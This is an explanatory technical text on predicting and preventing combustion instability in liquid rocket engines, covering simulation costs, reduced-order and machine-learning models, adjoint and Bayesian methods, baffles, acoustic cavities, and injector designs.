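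Researchers usually describe BKD's instability as a loop in which the chamber and the oxygen tubes excite each other. Brokof, Guzmán-Iñigo and colleagues (2023) write in *Injection-coupling instabilities in the BKD combustor* that recent experiments suggest the oxygen injectors may instead oscillate by themselves and drive the chamber. An LES of a single injector produced such an oscillation in the flow through the small orifice where the oxygen enters. If this happens in the real chamber, a simulation of all 42 injectors would have to resolve the orifices too. Otherwise, it might need an artificial disturbance to start an instability that arises on its own in the real engine.

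### The case for optimism and the case against

Optimists can point to quick progress. In 2016 the simulated BKD chamber needed a pulse to become unstable, in 2017 it became unstable by itself, and in 2022 the simulation gave the right dominant mode at an unstable condition. Schmitt and colleagues called even their reversed result very encouraging for this reason. They also suspected that the error came from the hydrogen passages, a problem that a finer grid can fix. JAXA expects full-scale LES to become a way to predict oscillations, because only a simulation of the complete chamber includes the waves that link it to all its injectors. Hardi and colleagues report that detailed simulations of DLR's newer single-injector rig let them predict how its flame responds to sound.

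Urbano, Douasbin and Selle, who had one of the best simulations available, wrote in 2017 that it was "almost impossible" to determine an engine's stability map and margins at the design stage with the tools then available. Later results give some support to this view. The oscillation in Schmitt and Staffelbach's simulation depended on the grid, and three computations of the same methane flame differed by up to a factor of two in heat release. In late 2026 Cookman and colleagues still described simulation data on such instabilities as scarce.

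The disagreement is largely about whether the remaining errors will shrink predictably. If they come mainly from coarse grids, researchers can refine the grid until the answer stops changing, and the method should then also work for new engines. The hydrogen results fit this explanation fairly well. The methane results fit it less well, because the choice of chemistry model and wall temperature also changed the outcome. Kerosene simulations would still depend on spray formulas even on a very fine grid.

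Another problem is that a team can refine its grid until the simulation matches BKD and still not know how fine a grid the next engine needs. A blind test would help. DLR can switch BKD's instability on and off by changing the hydrogen's temperature. Before DLR fires a new operating point, several teams could each submit the temperature at which they expect it to become unstable. A correct forecast would still concern a chamber only 8 cm wide, but it would be much stronger evidence than another match to an old test.

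## The cost of simulating a whole engine, and cheaper models

If the errors in large-eddy simulation come mainly from coarse grids, engineers can reduce them with finer ones, as long as they have enough computing time. Gatza and Huang estimate that simulating a small engine with dozens of injectors takes more than 10 million CPU-hours on a coarse grid and more than a billion on a fine one, where one CPU-hour is one processor core working for an hour. Both figures come from Urbano and colleagues' work on BKD. Gatza and Huang scaled up the size of the simulated region to get their own estimate of more than 10 billion CPU-hours for an engine with hundreds of injectors.

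On a machine with ten million cores, all of them fully used, the estimates work out as follows.

| Simulation | CPU-hours | One run | Fifty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small engine, coarse grid | 10 million | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Small engine, fine grid | 1 billion | 4 days | 7 months |
| Full-size engine, fine grid | 10 billion | 6 weeks | 6 years |

Fifty runs is a modest design study. Two injector designs, each at five thrust levels and five mixture ratios, would use them all up.

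### Why finer grids cost so much

Halving the spacing of a grid in all three directions makes eight times as many cells. In the simplest methods, called explicit, it also halves the time step, because a wave may cross only a fraction of a cell in one step. For one family of explicit methods, *Sweep-based, implicit solutions of the multidimensional BGK equation on unstructured grids* (2026) gives the limit as

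$$\Delta t\le\frac{1}{d}\,\frac{1}{2k+1}\,\frac{h_{\min}}{v_{\max}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $k$ the order of the polynomials that describe the flow inside each cell, $h_{\min}$ the size of the smallest cell and $v_{\max}$ the fastest speed in the calculation. The cost of a run is therefore proportional to $1/h^4$, and halving the spacing multiplies it by 16.

The smallest cell sets the time step for the whole chamber. Urbano and colleagues used five cells across BKD's 0.25 mm hydrogen gaps, so their smallest cells were about 0.05 mm wide. With $d=3$, $k=1$ and waves moving at 1,500 m/s, the formula allows steps of about 4 nanoseconds, so simulating 20 milliseconds of engine time takes more than five million steps. Implicit methods allow longer steps, but each step takes more computation, and the steps must still be short enough to capture the sound waves and the flame.

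The same rule gives a rough check on the estimates. Urbano and colleagues' simulation used 70 million cells, and they thought at least 500 million were necessary. That is about seven times as many cells, which would take about 14 times the computing time, or over 100 million CPU-hours. Gatza and Huang's estimate of a billion CPU-hours corresponds to a grid of about two billion cells. Since all of these figures are lower limits, they don't contradict each other, but they could easily be off by a factor of ten.

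For a big engine, scaling up only the size of the simulated region probably underestimates the computation needed, because big chambers also oscillate more slowly. In 20 milliseconds, BKD's 10,000 Hz wave completes 200 cycles, while the F-1's 500 Hz wave completes ten. A simulated bomb test of the F-1 would have to cover at least 45 milliseconds to show whether the chamber recovered within its time limit.

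### How far current machines reach

The largest supercomputers now do most of their work on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) compares the two kinds of processor on Frontier, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. On each of its nodes, the GPUs ran more than 17 times as fast as the node's 64 ordinary cores. Frontier has 9,856 nodes, so by this measure it does the work of

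$$17\times 64\times 9{,}856\approx 10.7\ \text{million cores}$$

and would finish the 10-billion-hour simulation in about 39 days. The comparison used a code for the ageing of metal alloys, though, and a combustion code might gain more or less from the GPUs.

Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy*, came closer to a direct test. They simulated an engine with 127 injectors burning methane and liquid oxygen at up to 200 atmospheres, using about 21 billion cells. They describe this as the first practical simulation of a rocket engine with more than 100 such injectors, but they ran it for only 100 time steps, to measure the software's speed. If each step lasted 10 nanoseconds, as in their benchmark, the run covered one microsecond, or 1/500 of a cycle at 2,000 Hz. That is too short to show whether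 the engine would be stable, and they report no comparison with a firing. Their largest run, with 618 billion cells, was a standard test of vortices and a flame in a box.

Their method gets much of its speed from two neural networks. One replaces the step-by-step calculation of the chemistry, and the other replaces the equations for the density, temperature and other properties of the dense fluid. Based on their sizes, the networks need about 45 million arithmetic operations per cell per time step. On a benchmark with 19 billion cells, the software reached 523 million billion operations per second on nearly all of Sunway, one of China's largest supercomputers. At that speed, one step of the engine simulation would take 1.8 seconds, and the two million steps needed to simulate 20 milliseconds would take six weeks.

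This matches the figure in the table partly by luck, because Guo and colleagues used a far finer grid than the one behind Gatza and Huang's estimate. Their grid has about 165 million cells per injector, while Urbano and colleagues' minimum for BKD was about 12 million. With 12 million per injector, simulating the same engine would take 1.5 billion cells and perhaps three days, if the software stayed as efficient with so few cells on each processor.

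Combustion accounts for most of the computing time. *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) treated exhaust plumes as an ideal gas without chemical reactions. Its largest test, on Frontier, had more than 100 trillion cells. Another simulation, of the plumes of about 1,500 engines, used 3.5 trillion cells and ran for seven hours on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer. One of Alps's 10,752 processors took 5.4 nanoseconds per cell per time step. At that rate, simulating 20 milliseconds on JAXA's grid of 5.9 billion points for the LE-X would take about two days on 1,000 processors, a tenth of the machine.

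A real engine simulation should fall between these two cases. Many modellers look up hydrogen flames in a table, which avoids computing most of the chemistry. GPU codes that include the chemistry are also improving. *MARUT* (2026) presents one for high-speed reacting flows and describes its efficient use of many GPUs as a milestone towards full production runs on the largest machines.

Supercomputers keep getting faster. In November 2026 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputing applications, for a quantum chemistry calculation. According to *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (赵, 2026), the calculation sustained 1.456 billion billion operations per second at full precision on 20,480 nodes of a machine called LingSheng, and 5.626 billion billion at mixed precision. The mixed-precision speed is about 11 times what Guo and colleagues reached on their 19-billion-cell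 benchmark, and would cut a six-week run to four days. A combustion code is unlikely to reach that speed, because flow calculations spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory.

Gatza and Huang's phrase "far out of reach" is therefore too strong for a single run of a hydrogen or methane engine. JAXA's second LE-X run had already covered several milliseconds, and a faster computer would not have corrected that run's unrealistic waves. But the phrase is fair for a design study. Even repeating a six-week run once at half the grid spacing, to check that the answer doesn't depend on the grid, would take almost two years. Simulating kerosene engines would also require a model of the spray, which none of these estimates includes.

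### Patterns instead of cells

Engineers have long reduced the computation needed by simplifying the physics, for example by using a coarser grid, fewer chemical reactions or two dimensions instead of three. Gatza and Huang warn that combustion is so sensitive that the simplified results often have limited relevance to the real system. Their reduced-order model keeps the equations but reduces the number of unknowns.

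The starting point is a short detailed simulation, from which they save snapshots of the pressure, velocity, temperature and composition in every cell. A standard technique called proper orthogonal decomposition finds the few patterns that best reproduce all the snapshots. The state of the gas then becomes

$$q(x,t)\approx \bar q(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i(t)\,\phi_i(x)$$

where $\bar q$ is the average state, $\phi_i$ are the patterns and $a_i$ their amplitudes. At each time step, the computer looks for the amplitudes that come closest to satisfying the original flow equations. To save more time, it checks the equations in only a small sample of the cells.

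Fixed patterns work badly for flames. A thin flame looks different at every position as it moves across 100 cells, so a few patterns from one moment can't describe it at the next. Gatza and Huang therefore change the patterns while the simulation runs.

For a full-size engine, the snapshots would have to come from a simulation of the whole engine, which takes too much computing power to run. They therefore train models of the parts and join them together. They tried this on a two-dimensional chamber with seven injectors side by side.

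First they divided the chamber into seven injectors and a downstream part containing the rest of the chamber and the nozzle. The five inner injectors are identical and the two next to the walls are mirror images, so three models were enough.

They trained the injector models on small pieces of the chamber. Because the flames of neighbouring injectors affect each other strongly, the inner injector had a neighbour on each side during training, and the wall injector had one. They surrounded the injectors with a buffer of hot gas whose outer boundaries let sound escape, since reflecting boundaries would have created acoustic modes that the full chamber doesn't have. They then simulated the whole chamber, using the trained models for the injectors and the full equations for the rest of the chamber downstream.

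Each training run supplied only 0.1 milliseconds of data, from which the researchers kept ten snapshots and seven patterns. They then connected the parts by requiring that whatever flows out of one part flows into the next, including gas that flows backwards into an injector. As the combined model ran, the computer corrected the patterns at every time step and chose new sample cells, 1% of the total, at every fifth step.

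### How the seven-injector test went

The reference was Gatza and Huang's own detailed simulation of the same flat chamber, with 370,000 cells. The simulated chamber burned methane with a mixture of oxygen and steam at 7.7 bar and was unstable by itself. Gatza and Huang compared 20 milliseconds of four cases. The first was the normal chamber. In the second, they suddenly shut off the fuel to the centre injector, and in the third, to the centre injector and one beside the wall. In the fourth, they made the recesses at the tips of the two wall injectors 50% longer.

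Shutting off fuel made the dominant oscillations slower and stronger, and the longer recesses made them much weaker. The reduced model reproduced both of these main changes, along with the average temperatures and the size of their fluctuations. This is impressive because the model was trained only on normal operation, for less time than one cycle of even a 5,500 Hz wave. It probably succeeded mostly because of the continual updating, which uses the flow equations again at every step.

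Updating also takes up much of the computing time the model saves. The model has seven amplitudes for each injector where the detailed simulation has 37,000 cells, but it ran only about 7.7 times as fast. At that speedup, the six-week run would take between five and six days and the fifty-run study nine months, not counting training time. The speedup could be quite different in three dimensions.

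The first of the test's two larger limitations is that the reference was another simulation. Close agreement shows that the reduced model reproduces the detailed one well, including any errors in its chemistry or treatment of turbulence, so both could have the same wrong stability boundary. Gatza and Huang plan to move on to a three-dimensional chamber with nine injectors, for which there are also experiments.

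The second is that the full simulation supplied starting states as well as the reference. Training of the downstream part started from a snapshot of that simulation, and every test of the reduced model began from the same state as the detailed run. For an engine too big to simulate in full, engineers wouldn't have such a state. They could start from rest or from an invented flow, but JAXA's experience suggests that artificial starting conditions can set off large waves.

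### Models that learn from data alone

Other groups leave out the flow equations and train a neural network to predict the next state of the gas directly. Such a surrogate can run very fast, but Gatza and Huang list three drawbacks. It may break physical laws, for example by creating mass from nothing. It usually works only in a narrow range around its training conditions. It also needs many detailed simulations to learn from, and for a full engine, producing them requires the heavy computation that the surrogate was meant to avoid.

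Guo and colleagues apply the same idea more cautiously. Their networks replace only the local chemistry and fluid properties, and the simulation still solves the usual equations for the flow. In their test, temperatures from the fastest version of the software differed from those of the original version by 0.3% on average and 1.5% at worst. The speed of sound varies as the square root of temperature, so even the worst error would shift it by less than 1%, compared with the 2% frequency gap that seems to have kept BKD stable. However, the original version also uses the networks, so this comparison doesn't show how much error the networks themselves introduce. Any mistakes in the 44 reactions that describe the methane flame would affect both versions, and neither would be valid for kerosene without new training.

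It is hard to know whether the training data contain the instability at all. Quinlan (2026), in *Ensemble Floquet Decomposition of a Transverse Combustion Instability in a Swirl-Stabilized Flame*, studied a burner that fires across a long duct, with pistons at both ends that change the duct's length. Among hundreds of piston settings, exactly one was unstable. If there were 300 settings, a random training sample of 30 would have a 90% chance of omitting the unstable one, and a model that always predicted stability would be right for 99.7% of the settings.

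Quinlan's data also show that an analysis can miss an instability. The unstable setting had a sharp peak in pressure at 170 Hz. Dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a fixed rule for turning each snapshot into the next and then extracts the frequencies, found no mode at that frequency. The strongest mode it found was a pair of vortices turning at about 1,000 Hz. Quinlan recovered the 170 Hz mode by comparing whole turns of the vortices instead of single snapshots. Gatza and Huang used dynamic mode decomposition to compare their two simulations. It did pick out the dominant waves there, so the comparison is probably sound, but agreement by this measure alone wouldn't guarantee that a model has captured every instability.

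### Every design change in one calculation

The models described so far predict what a given design will do. If they predict that it will oscillate, the designer needs to know what to change. An engine has thousands of dimensions and flow rates, and changing each one and rerunning the model to find its effect would take thousands of runs. Adjoint methods calculate all of these effects at once.

Juniper and Sujith write the acoustics of a chamber and its flame as a matrix equation,

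$$L(s,p)\,q=0$$

where $q$ is the pattern of the wave, $p$ is any design parameter, and $s$ contains the growth rate (its real part) and the frequency (its imaginary part). A small change $\delta p$ changes both $s$ and $q$, so that

$$\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}\,\delta p+\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,\delta s\right)q+L\,\delta q=0$$

The expensive part is $\delta q$, the new shape of the wave, which is different for every parameter. The trick is to find a second pattern, the adjoint $q^\dagger$, for which $q^{\dagger H}L=0$ (the $H$ means that the vector is transposed and its complex numbers conjugated). Multiplying the equation by $q^{\dagger H}$ makes the last term vanish, which leaves

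$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p}=-\frac{q^{\dagger H}\,(\partial L/\partial p)\,q}{q^{\dagger H}\,(\partial L/\partial s)\,q}$$

The same two patterns work for every parameter, so once the computer has them, each further sensitivity takes only a few multiplications. The calculation has to be repeated for each unstable mode, but usually only a few modes are unstable.

For the tube with a weak flame in the time-lag example, the formula gives the sensitivity of the first mode's growth rate to the lag as $\pi\beta\cos(\pi\tau)$, which is $-\pi\beta$ at $\tau=1$. Lengthening the lag by 0.1 should therefore lower the growth rate by $0.314\beta$. This agrees closely with the direct calculation, in which the growth rate falls from $+0.156\beta$ to $-0.156\beta$.

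The method can also show where to put a damping device. Engineers often place resonators where the pressure swings are largest. Juniper and Sujith show that a better guide is the pressure pattern multiplied by the adjoint pattern, because the resonator responds to the pressure, and the adjoint determines how strongly that response affects the wave. The method predicts that a wire mesh in a tube works best at the ends, and Rigas and colleagues confirmed this by experiment. Mensah and Moeck used adjoints to place dampers in a model of a ring-shaped gas-turbine combustor.

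These sensitivities hold only for small changes. Extrapolating linearly from the slope at $\tau=1$ to $\tau=2$ gives a growth rate of $-3.1\beta$, but the true value is zero. A designer who wants a large change has to make it in small steps and recalculate the sensitivities after each one. Near the double roots, where two modes coincide, the denominator approaches zero and the predicted sensitivity becomes very large, so the linear estimate may be inaccurate even for a small step.

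An adjoint calculation needs no training data, but its result depends on the lag and flame strength used in the model. Suppose the model has a lag of 0.55 and the real flame has a lag of 0.45. Both give the same growth rate, so measuring it wouldn't reveal the error. But the slopes of growth rate against lag have opposite signs, so an engineer following the model would lengthen the lag, which would at first make the oscillation in the real chamber grow faster.

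### Fitting the model to a rig

One way to get better values is to combine what engineers already believe with what a rig shows. Bayes's rule does this by treating each uncertain parameter $\theta$ as a range of possible values with different probabilities:

$$P(\theta\mid\text{data})\propto P(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here the prior, $P(\theta)$, is the belief about $\theta$ before the test, and $P(\text{data}\mid\theta)$ is how well each value of $\theta$ explains the new measurements. In the series of rigs that Juniper and Sujith recommend, the result from each rig becomes the prior for the next.

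In the tube example, with $\beta$ positive, the first mode is unstable if the lag is below 1.00. Suppose that small-rig tests give a lag of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.10. The chance of instability is then 50%. A more realistic rig then gives 1.08 with a standard error of 0.05. Bayes's rule weights each value by one over its error squared, which gives a combined lag of 1.064 with a standard error of 0.045. The chance of instability falls to about 8%.

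This assumes that the engine has the same lag as the rig. If engineers think the engine's different pressure and spray could shift the lag by another 0.10 or so either way, the total error grows to 0.11 and the chance of instability rises to 28%. Further testing on the same rig would not reduce that extra uncertainty, because it comes from the difference between the rig and the engine. The 0.10 is a judgement, but an engineer who left it out would be much too confident.

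Bayesian fitting would still improve on Yu and colleagues' method for choosing their correction factor of 1.8. They matched a single measured growth rate, although growth rates in the Purdue rig sometimes varied between firings. A Bayesian fit would have given a range of factors, and the model might well have predicted stability for some of them.

Adjoint methods reduce the computation needed for such fits by calculating the slope of the growth rate with respect to each parameter. The error in the growth rate is roughly the error in the lag times the slope for the lag, so the model does not have to be run for hundreds of possible lags. In the tube, an error of 0.045 in the lag produces an error of $0.14\beta$ in the growth rate. The slopes also show which parameter contributes most to the uncertainty and is therefore most worth measuring.

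### Warnings from a running engine

A more immediate use of machine learning is to watch an engine's sensors for signs that an instability is about to start. *Machine Learning based Ensemble Flame Regime Classification for Mesoscale Combustors* (Ganesh, Aravind and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In 2021, Waxenegger-Wilfing, Sengupta and colleagues, including DLR's Armbruster and Hardi, trained a program to predict the onset of high-frequency instability from pressure signals in a rocket combustor that burned liquid oxygen and hydrogen.

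Waxenegger-Wilfing and colleagues used recurrence analysis, which looks for moments when the signal returns to an earlier state. The computer treats several pressure readings, taken a fixed delay apart, as the coordinates of one point, and marks every pair of times whose points lie close together. Random combustion noise gives scattered marks, and a regular oscillation gives long diagonal lines. Numbers that summarise these patterns go to a classifier, which learns from past firings which patterns come before an instability. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between those patterns and the rest. Later work, including a 2023 study by Sengupta and several of the same colleagues, has tried other kinds of machine learning, such as Bayesian networks and convolutional autoencoders.

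A warning could save hardware on the test stand by letting operators or an automatic system change the mixture or shut the engine down. It has to come early, because screech can build up in a fraction of a second and valves take time to close. Early signs are most likely when the engine drifts slowly towards its stability boundary. In a bistable chamber, a sudden disturbance can start the oscillation from smooth burning, and the earlier signal may contain no warning.

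The classifier can also recognise only the kinds of instability in its training data. Another engine has other frequencies and may become unstable for a different reason, with different warning signs. Training examples are expensive because each one requires driving a real chamber into instability, so researchers often cut a recording into many overlapping pieces to get more of them. Ganesh and colleagues did this with a small methane flame in a 5 mm quartz tube, and their program sorted three types of flame behaviour with high accuracy. But the pieces came from only 18 combinations of flow speed and mixture, so even thousands of them provide less information about a new condition than their number suggests.

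None of this helps a designer choose an injector before an engine has been built and fired, because the classifier's input is the pressure in the chamber during combustion.

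## Designs that damp or avoid instability

An engineer who can't predict a flame's time lag can try to build a chamber in which the lag doesn't matter. In the tube model, suppose that every mode also loses energy to friction and other effects, so that without a flame it would decay at a rate $\sigma$. The growth rate becomes

$$\beta\sin(k\pi\tau)-\sigma$$

The sine never exceeds one, so if $\sigma$ is larger than $\beta$, small oscillations die away whatever the lag. The engineer then needs only an upper limit on how strongly the flame can respond. That limit is much easier to estimate than the lag to within 10%, which is the best argument for designing with a wide margin instead of trying to predict stability exactly.

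NASA's *Liquid propellant rocket combustion instability* (Harrje, 1972) brings together theory and experiment and compares the alternative approaches. NASA's *Liquid Rocket Engine Combustion Stabilization Devices* (1974) covers the hardware. It describes baffles, which reduce the coupling between the burning and the gas motion (lowering $\beta$ in the formula), and acoustic absorbers, which increase damping (raising $\sigma$). A designer can also choose an injector or a chamber size that keeps the flame's response weak.

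### Baffles

Hannum, Bloomer and Goelz, in *Stabilizing Effects of Several Injector Face Baffle Configurations on Screech*, compared 17 baffle arrangements in 94 firings at NASA's Lewis Research Center. They used a hydrogen-oxygen chamber 27 cm wide with an injector especially prone to screech. In each firing they cooled the hydrogen until screech began or the test stand could cool it no further. The colder the hydrogen could get before screech began, the more stable the design. Some of the results follow, with five times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight except where noted.

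| Baffle | Length | Hydrogen temperature at which screech began |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72 K |
| Four spokes | 2.5 cm | 47 K |
| Four spokes | 5.1 cm | No screech down to the limit of about 31 K |
| 25 compartments | 1.9 cm | 48 K |
| 25 compartments | 2.5 cm | No screech down to the limit |
| 100 compartments | 2.5 cm | 43 K in one of four firings (mixture ratio 5.4) |

Every 5.1 cm long baffle kept combustion stable down to the limit, even one that divided the chamber into only three compartments. Baffles half as long worked well only if the compartments were less than about 10 cm across.

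Engineers still disagree about why baffles work. Hannum and colleagues list four explanations. The compartments between baffles have higher natural frequencies than the whole chamber, perhaps too high for the flame to respond to. The baffles' surfaces add friction. The baffles also keep sideways gas motion from disturbing the local mixture, and they block the path of the wave.

The first explanation can be checked with a rough calculation. The F-1's 13 compartments averaged about 25 cm across, so gas sloshing inside one would oscillate at around 2,400 Hz, far above the chamber's 500 Hz. But baffles lower the frequency of the wave in the chamber as a whole, because it has to travel around them. Earlier work that Hannum and colleagues cite found a drop of about 9% for each inch of baffle. Sensors downstream of the baffles would probably miss any faster oscillation inside the compartments.

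Hannum and colleagues suggest that the baffles shelter the propellants during the most sensitive part of the burning. In their engine, combustion finished within 5 to 8 cm of the injector, which fits the success of the 5 cm baffles.

They found no sign that baffles damped an established oscillation. Baffled chambers did screech less violently, but so did unbaffled ones that NASA had made more stable by redistributing the propellant flow. In the M-1, baffles did nearly the opposite, weakening the screech without changing the hydrogen temperature at which it began. Without baffles, the kerosene-burning H-1 never recovered from a disturbance, according to Oefelein and Yang. Baffles helped in all three engines, but a designer could not have predicted from one engine how they would help in the next.

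Calculations don't settle the matter either. In some, the damping comes mainly from energy lost as gas flows back and forth past the baffle blades, which would make a baffle partly an absorber. In others, the wave's pressure concentrates at the injector face inside the compartments, where it could drive pressure-sensitive burning more strongly.

The main drawback of baffles is that they need cooling. Of the 11 baffles in the Lewis tests that were stable down to the temperature limit, nine gave slightly better combustion efficiency than the estimated value for an unbaffled chamber. But these baffles were uncooled steel, and some burned away in firings that lasted at most about three seconds. When a three-spoke baffle had burned back from 5.1 to about 4.1 cm, the chamber screeched at 35 K. Flight engines usually cool their baffles with propellant, which then burns less efficiently, as it did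 in the F-1. The baffles also have to fit closely, because propellant can collect in the gaps and explode.

### Tuned cavities

An acoustic cavity is a small side chamber that opens into the combustion chamber. The simplest form is a quarter-wave tube, which is closed at the far end. At its resonant frequency, gas rushes in and out of the open end, losing energy through friction and by forming vortices. For a tube of length $L$ filled with gas in which sound travels at speed $c$, that frequency is

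$$f=\frac{c}{4L}$$

If a quarter-wave tube contains the same gas as the chamber, with a speed of sound of 1,200 m/s, it must be 1,200/(4 × 500), or 0.60 m, long to damp a 500 Hz mode. That is longer than the F-1 chamber's radius.

The gas in the tube is usually cooler than the gas in the chamber, though, so sound travels more slowly in it. If the chamber is at 3,570 K and the tube at 1,000 K, and the gas is otherwise the same, sound in the tube travels at about 635 m/s. The tube should then be 0.32 m long to damp the 500 Hz mode. The 0.60 m tube would resonate at 265 Hz and do little to damp that mode.

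At Lewis, Phillips measured the temperature and composition of the gas in small cavities behind rows of holes in the wall of a hydrogen-oxygen engine. Just before screech began, the gas in most of the cavities was at about 444 K, while the main combustion temperature was 2,780 K. The gas also contained much more hydrogen than engineers had assumed, which makes sound travel faster. Using the old assumption would have put the calculated resonant frequency off by a factor of two and the absorption off by a factor of five to ten. The new measurements were still uncertain because each gas sample was about seven times the volume of the cavity, so much of it came from outside, and the cavity cooled by some 280 K during sampling.

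One remedy is to feed a known gas into the cavity. Phillips suggested hydrogen or helium. In *Advanced acoustic cavity technology*, Hines, Oberg and Kusak (1974) later measured temperatures and compositions in firings with and without a hydrogen feed. They used these firings to develop a simplified procedure for predicting the speed of sound in a cavity.

A designer also has to choose which frequency to absorb. With one of Phillips's injectors, full screech was strongest at 5,500 Hz, but the cavities worked best when he tuned them to a weak 6,600 Hz oscillation that appeared before the screech. The cavities' position mattered even more. Nearly all the benefit came from the row of holes 1.9 cm from the injector, rather than the rows farther downstream.

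Tuning would be difficult even if the temperature were known exactly. In *Resonance Frequencies and Damping of a Combustor Acoustically Coupled to an Absorber*, Oschwald, Faragó and colleagues attached a single tube to a chamber 20 cm wide filled with ordinary air. The tube had less than 1% of the chamber's volume, and its length matched the first tangential mode. Microphones recorded two resonances, one slightly below that mode's frequency and one slightly above it, instead of a single resonance at that frequency.

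Their simplified model shows why. For a straight chamber of length $L_1$ joined to a tube of length $L_2$, with $S$ the ratio of the tube's cross-section to the chamber's, the resonances satisfy

$$\tan(kL_1)=-S\tan(kL_2),\qquad k=\frac{2\pi f}{c}$$

A tuned tube has $L_2=L_1/2$. At the chamber's original frequency $kL_1=\pi$, so the left side is zero while the right side is infinite, and the original mode can't exist. Now let the frequency differ from it by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. The left side is then about $\pi\varepsilon$ and the right side about $2S/(\pi\varepsilon)$, which gives

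$$\varepsilon\approx\pm\frac{\sqrt{2S}}{\pi}$$

If the tube has 1% of the chamber's cross-section, the two new modes have frequencies about 4.5% below and above the original. The designer then has two modes to damp, and the tube is not exactly tuned to either.

The round chamber also had a third resonance, at exactly the original frequency. It appeared when the experimenters moved the microphone around the wall, away from the line through the tube. This resonance is the sideways wave in the orientation that leaves the pressure at the tube's mouth constant, so the tube can't affect it. Engines therefore use rings of cavities. A simulation of a chamber with 40 cavities showed that mode splitting matters there too. Oschwald and colleagues conclude that the textbook length doesn't give the best damping.

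Cavities don't have to stand in the flame as baffles do, but Spencer notes that they make the chamber harder to manufacture and can be difficult to cool.

### Coaxial hydrogen-oxygen injectors

In most hydrogen engines, the hydrogen first cools the chamber and reaches the injector as a gas. It then flows at high speed around a slower jet of liquid oxygen and breaks it up. Spencer, drawing on experience rather than a count of firings, considers engines of this type virtually immune to screech. He cites the RL10, a long-serving American upper-stage engine, and the Space Shuttle's main engine. The Shuttle engine's designers included baffles and resonators from the start, but he says it is stable without them.

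This advantage can disappear. At Lewis, the engines used by Phillips and by Hannum and colleagues both had coaxial injectors, and they screeched when the hydrogen got too cold. DLR's BKD chamber screeched with fairly warm hydrogen, when a chamber mode matched a mode of the oxygen injectors. *Injector-Driven Combustion Instabilities in a Hydrogen/Oxygen Rocket Combustor* reports that engineers tested this explanation by changing the injectors' length. Japan's LE-9 had trouble at full scale.

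Researchers can't easily tell how far an engine is from losing its stability because they don't know which process keeps it stable. Puissant, Kaltz and colleagues (1994) give several ways an engine could lose stability in *Shear coaxial injector instability mechanisms*. As the hydrogen slows relative to the oxygen, it may break up the oxygen jet less well. The pressure drop on the gas side may change and let the feed system couple with the oscillation. A stabilizing pocket of recirculating gas may also disappear. A designer would protect a different quantity in each case.

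Hydrogen's stability record doesn't necessarily apply to methane, even with similar injectors. Jensen and colleagues ran their oxygen-methane programme to find out whether hydrocarbon fuels could match hydrogen's stability. Martin and colleagues found instabilities with liquefied natural gas under conditions similar to those of an upper-stage engine. Simulations in *Impact of Fuel Injection Temperature Dynamics on the Stability of Liquid Oxygen-Methane* became unstable when the methane was cold. An injector resonance at 7,500 Hz appeared in both the stable and the unstable simulations, so finding a resonance isn't enough to predict an instability.

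Hydrogen's drawbacks mostly affect the rest of the rocket. Liquid hydrogen has less than a tenth of kerosene's density, so it needs much larger tanks, and it must be kept near 20 K to stay liquid.

### Pintle injectors

A pintle injector replaces hundreds of small elements with one large one. One propellant flows outward from a central post and hits a sheet of the other propellant flowing along the outside of the post. The American company TRW developed the design and used it in the engine that landed Apollo astronauts on the Moon.

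Stoddard (1993) of TRW writes in *Inherent stability of central element coaxial liquid-liquid injectors* that the company had never had combustion instability in any of its pintle engines in over thirty years. The engines had thrusts from 5 to 250,000 pounds and chamber pressures from 10 to 3,500 psi, and burned many propellant combinations. Some throttled by as much as 19 to 1. None had baffles or acoustic cavities. About 200 had flown without a failure.

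This record is broad enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, but it is a manufacturer's summary. Many of the engines were small, and small engines seldom screech with any injector. If the 200 flights are treated as equal trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5% per engine. Stoddard also says that TRW typically did not treat instability as a design issue, so the years without trouble don't show how hard anyone tried to provoke it.

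TRW later built a much larger hydrogen-burning pintle engine. In 2000 Spaceflight Now reported the company's claim of "absolute combustion stability" in tests at full thrust and at 65%. The tests covered several designs, because engineers changed the pintle three times along the way, but the claim would need damp times to support it.

Pintle engines can chug. *Experimental study on the combustion and pressure drop* reports low-frequency oscillations in hot tests with liquid oxygen and traces them mainly to a low pressure drop across the injector. Summerfield's theory explains this without reference to the injector's shape. The result doesn't contradict TRW's record on screech, which is a high-frequency instability, but it does show that claims of stability need to specify the frequency.

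Stoddard admits that no definitive study had established why pintle engines are stable. Without that explanation, their record of stability is hard to extrapolate beyond the sizes and pressures already tested. Spencer's general rule is that fewer, larger injector elements improve stability but reduce efficiency. The pintle is an extreme case of such a design, although Stoddard claims it has excellent combustion performance and low manufacturing costs.

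### Injecting both propellants as gas

In a full-flow engine, all the fuel and all the oxygen pass through small preliminary burners and the turbines that drive the pumps. Both reach the main chamber as hot gas or, at high pressure, as a fluid that forms no droplets. SpaceX's methane-burning Raptor works this way.

It is reasonable to expect better stability without droplets. Spencer attributes screech mainly to interactions between gas and liquid that involve both propellants. Removing the droplets also removes the atomization and vaporization terms from Sirignano's sum for the time lag, and these are the least certain part of the calculation. But the mixing and reaction times remain. Gas moving at 200 m/s takes 0.25 ms to travel 5 cm. If it burned at that distance, the lag would be half a period at 2,000 Hz, and in Crocco and Cheng's theory a lag of half a period drives a wave hardest.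 Removing the droplets could therefore stabilize a low mode and leave a higher one at risk of instability.

Gas injection isn't enough by itself to prevent instability. The clearest evidence is Purdue's rig with the sliding inlet, which oscillated strongly even when it burned gaseous methane. *Physics-Aware Neural Network Flame Closure for Combustion Instability Modeling* (2021) describes the rig as an accepted benchmark for computer models of instability in liquid rocket engines, despite its gaseous propellants. But the rig has one injector, runs at far lower pressure than a full-flow engine and oscillates lengthwise, so its instability doesn't imply that Raptor has the same problem.

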